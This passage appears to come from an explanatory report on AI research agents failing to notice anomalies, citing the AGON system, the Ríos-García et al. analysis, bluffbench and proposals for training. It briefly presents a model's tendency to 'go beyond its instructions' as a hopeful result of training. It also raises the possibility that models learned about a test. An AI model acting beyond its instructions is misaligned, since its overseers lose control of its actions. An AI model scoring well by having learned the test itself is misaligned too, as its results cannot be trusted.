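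Experience with a working system suggests the same conclusion. In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that pairs agents with independent critics, which run on different models where possible. They list "anomaly blindness" and "visual anomaly blindness" among its remaining failures, and say that no agent in the system could detect these, so a person had to keep watch. They base this judgement on several months of use, without counts or a controlled comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments. But their critics had to catch whatever went wrong in real projects, which is harder than finding a pneumothorax in a short description.

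Ríos-García and colleagues argue that software built around a model can't repair the model's reasoning. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of software accounted for 1.5%. They also gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps helped in tasks with a known procedure, but in tasks that required hypotheses, the agents improved only when the record was nearly complete. However, the team compared only two fairly similar kinds of software, neither of which had an independent critic, so the 1.5% doesn't show that a critic would be useless.

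Training may correct some of these failures. Models improved on bluffbench within a few months, which shows that at least one of the failures was not permanent, although Posit can't rule out that some models had learned about the test itself. Opus 4.8's tendency to report urgent findings suggests that training can make a model go beyond its instructions. Ríos-García and colleagues propose using their simulated laboratories to reward models for their reasoning as well as their answers. Bisht and colleagues want models to learn from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish, and to keep a lasting record of their beliefs and revise it when an anomaly appears.

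Training of this kind needs examples of anomalies that somebody already understands. A model could learn to report collapsed lungs, stuck sensors and missing genes reliably and still ignore a kind of anomaly missing from its examples. Anomaly detectors trained on labelled examples have the same weakness. A general model has a better chance of overcoming it because it can compare a strange result with what it has learned in other fields.
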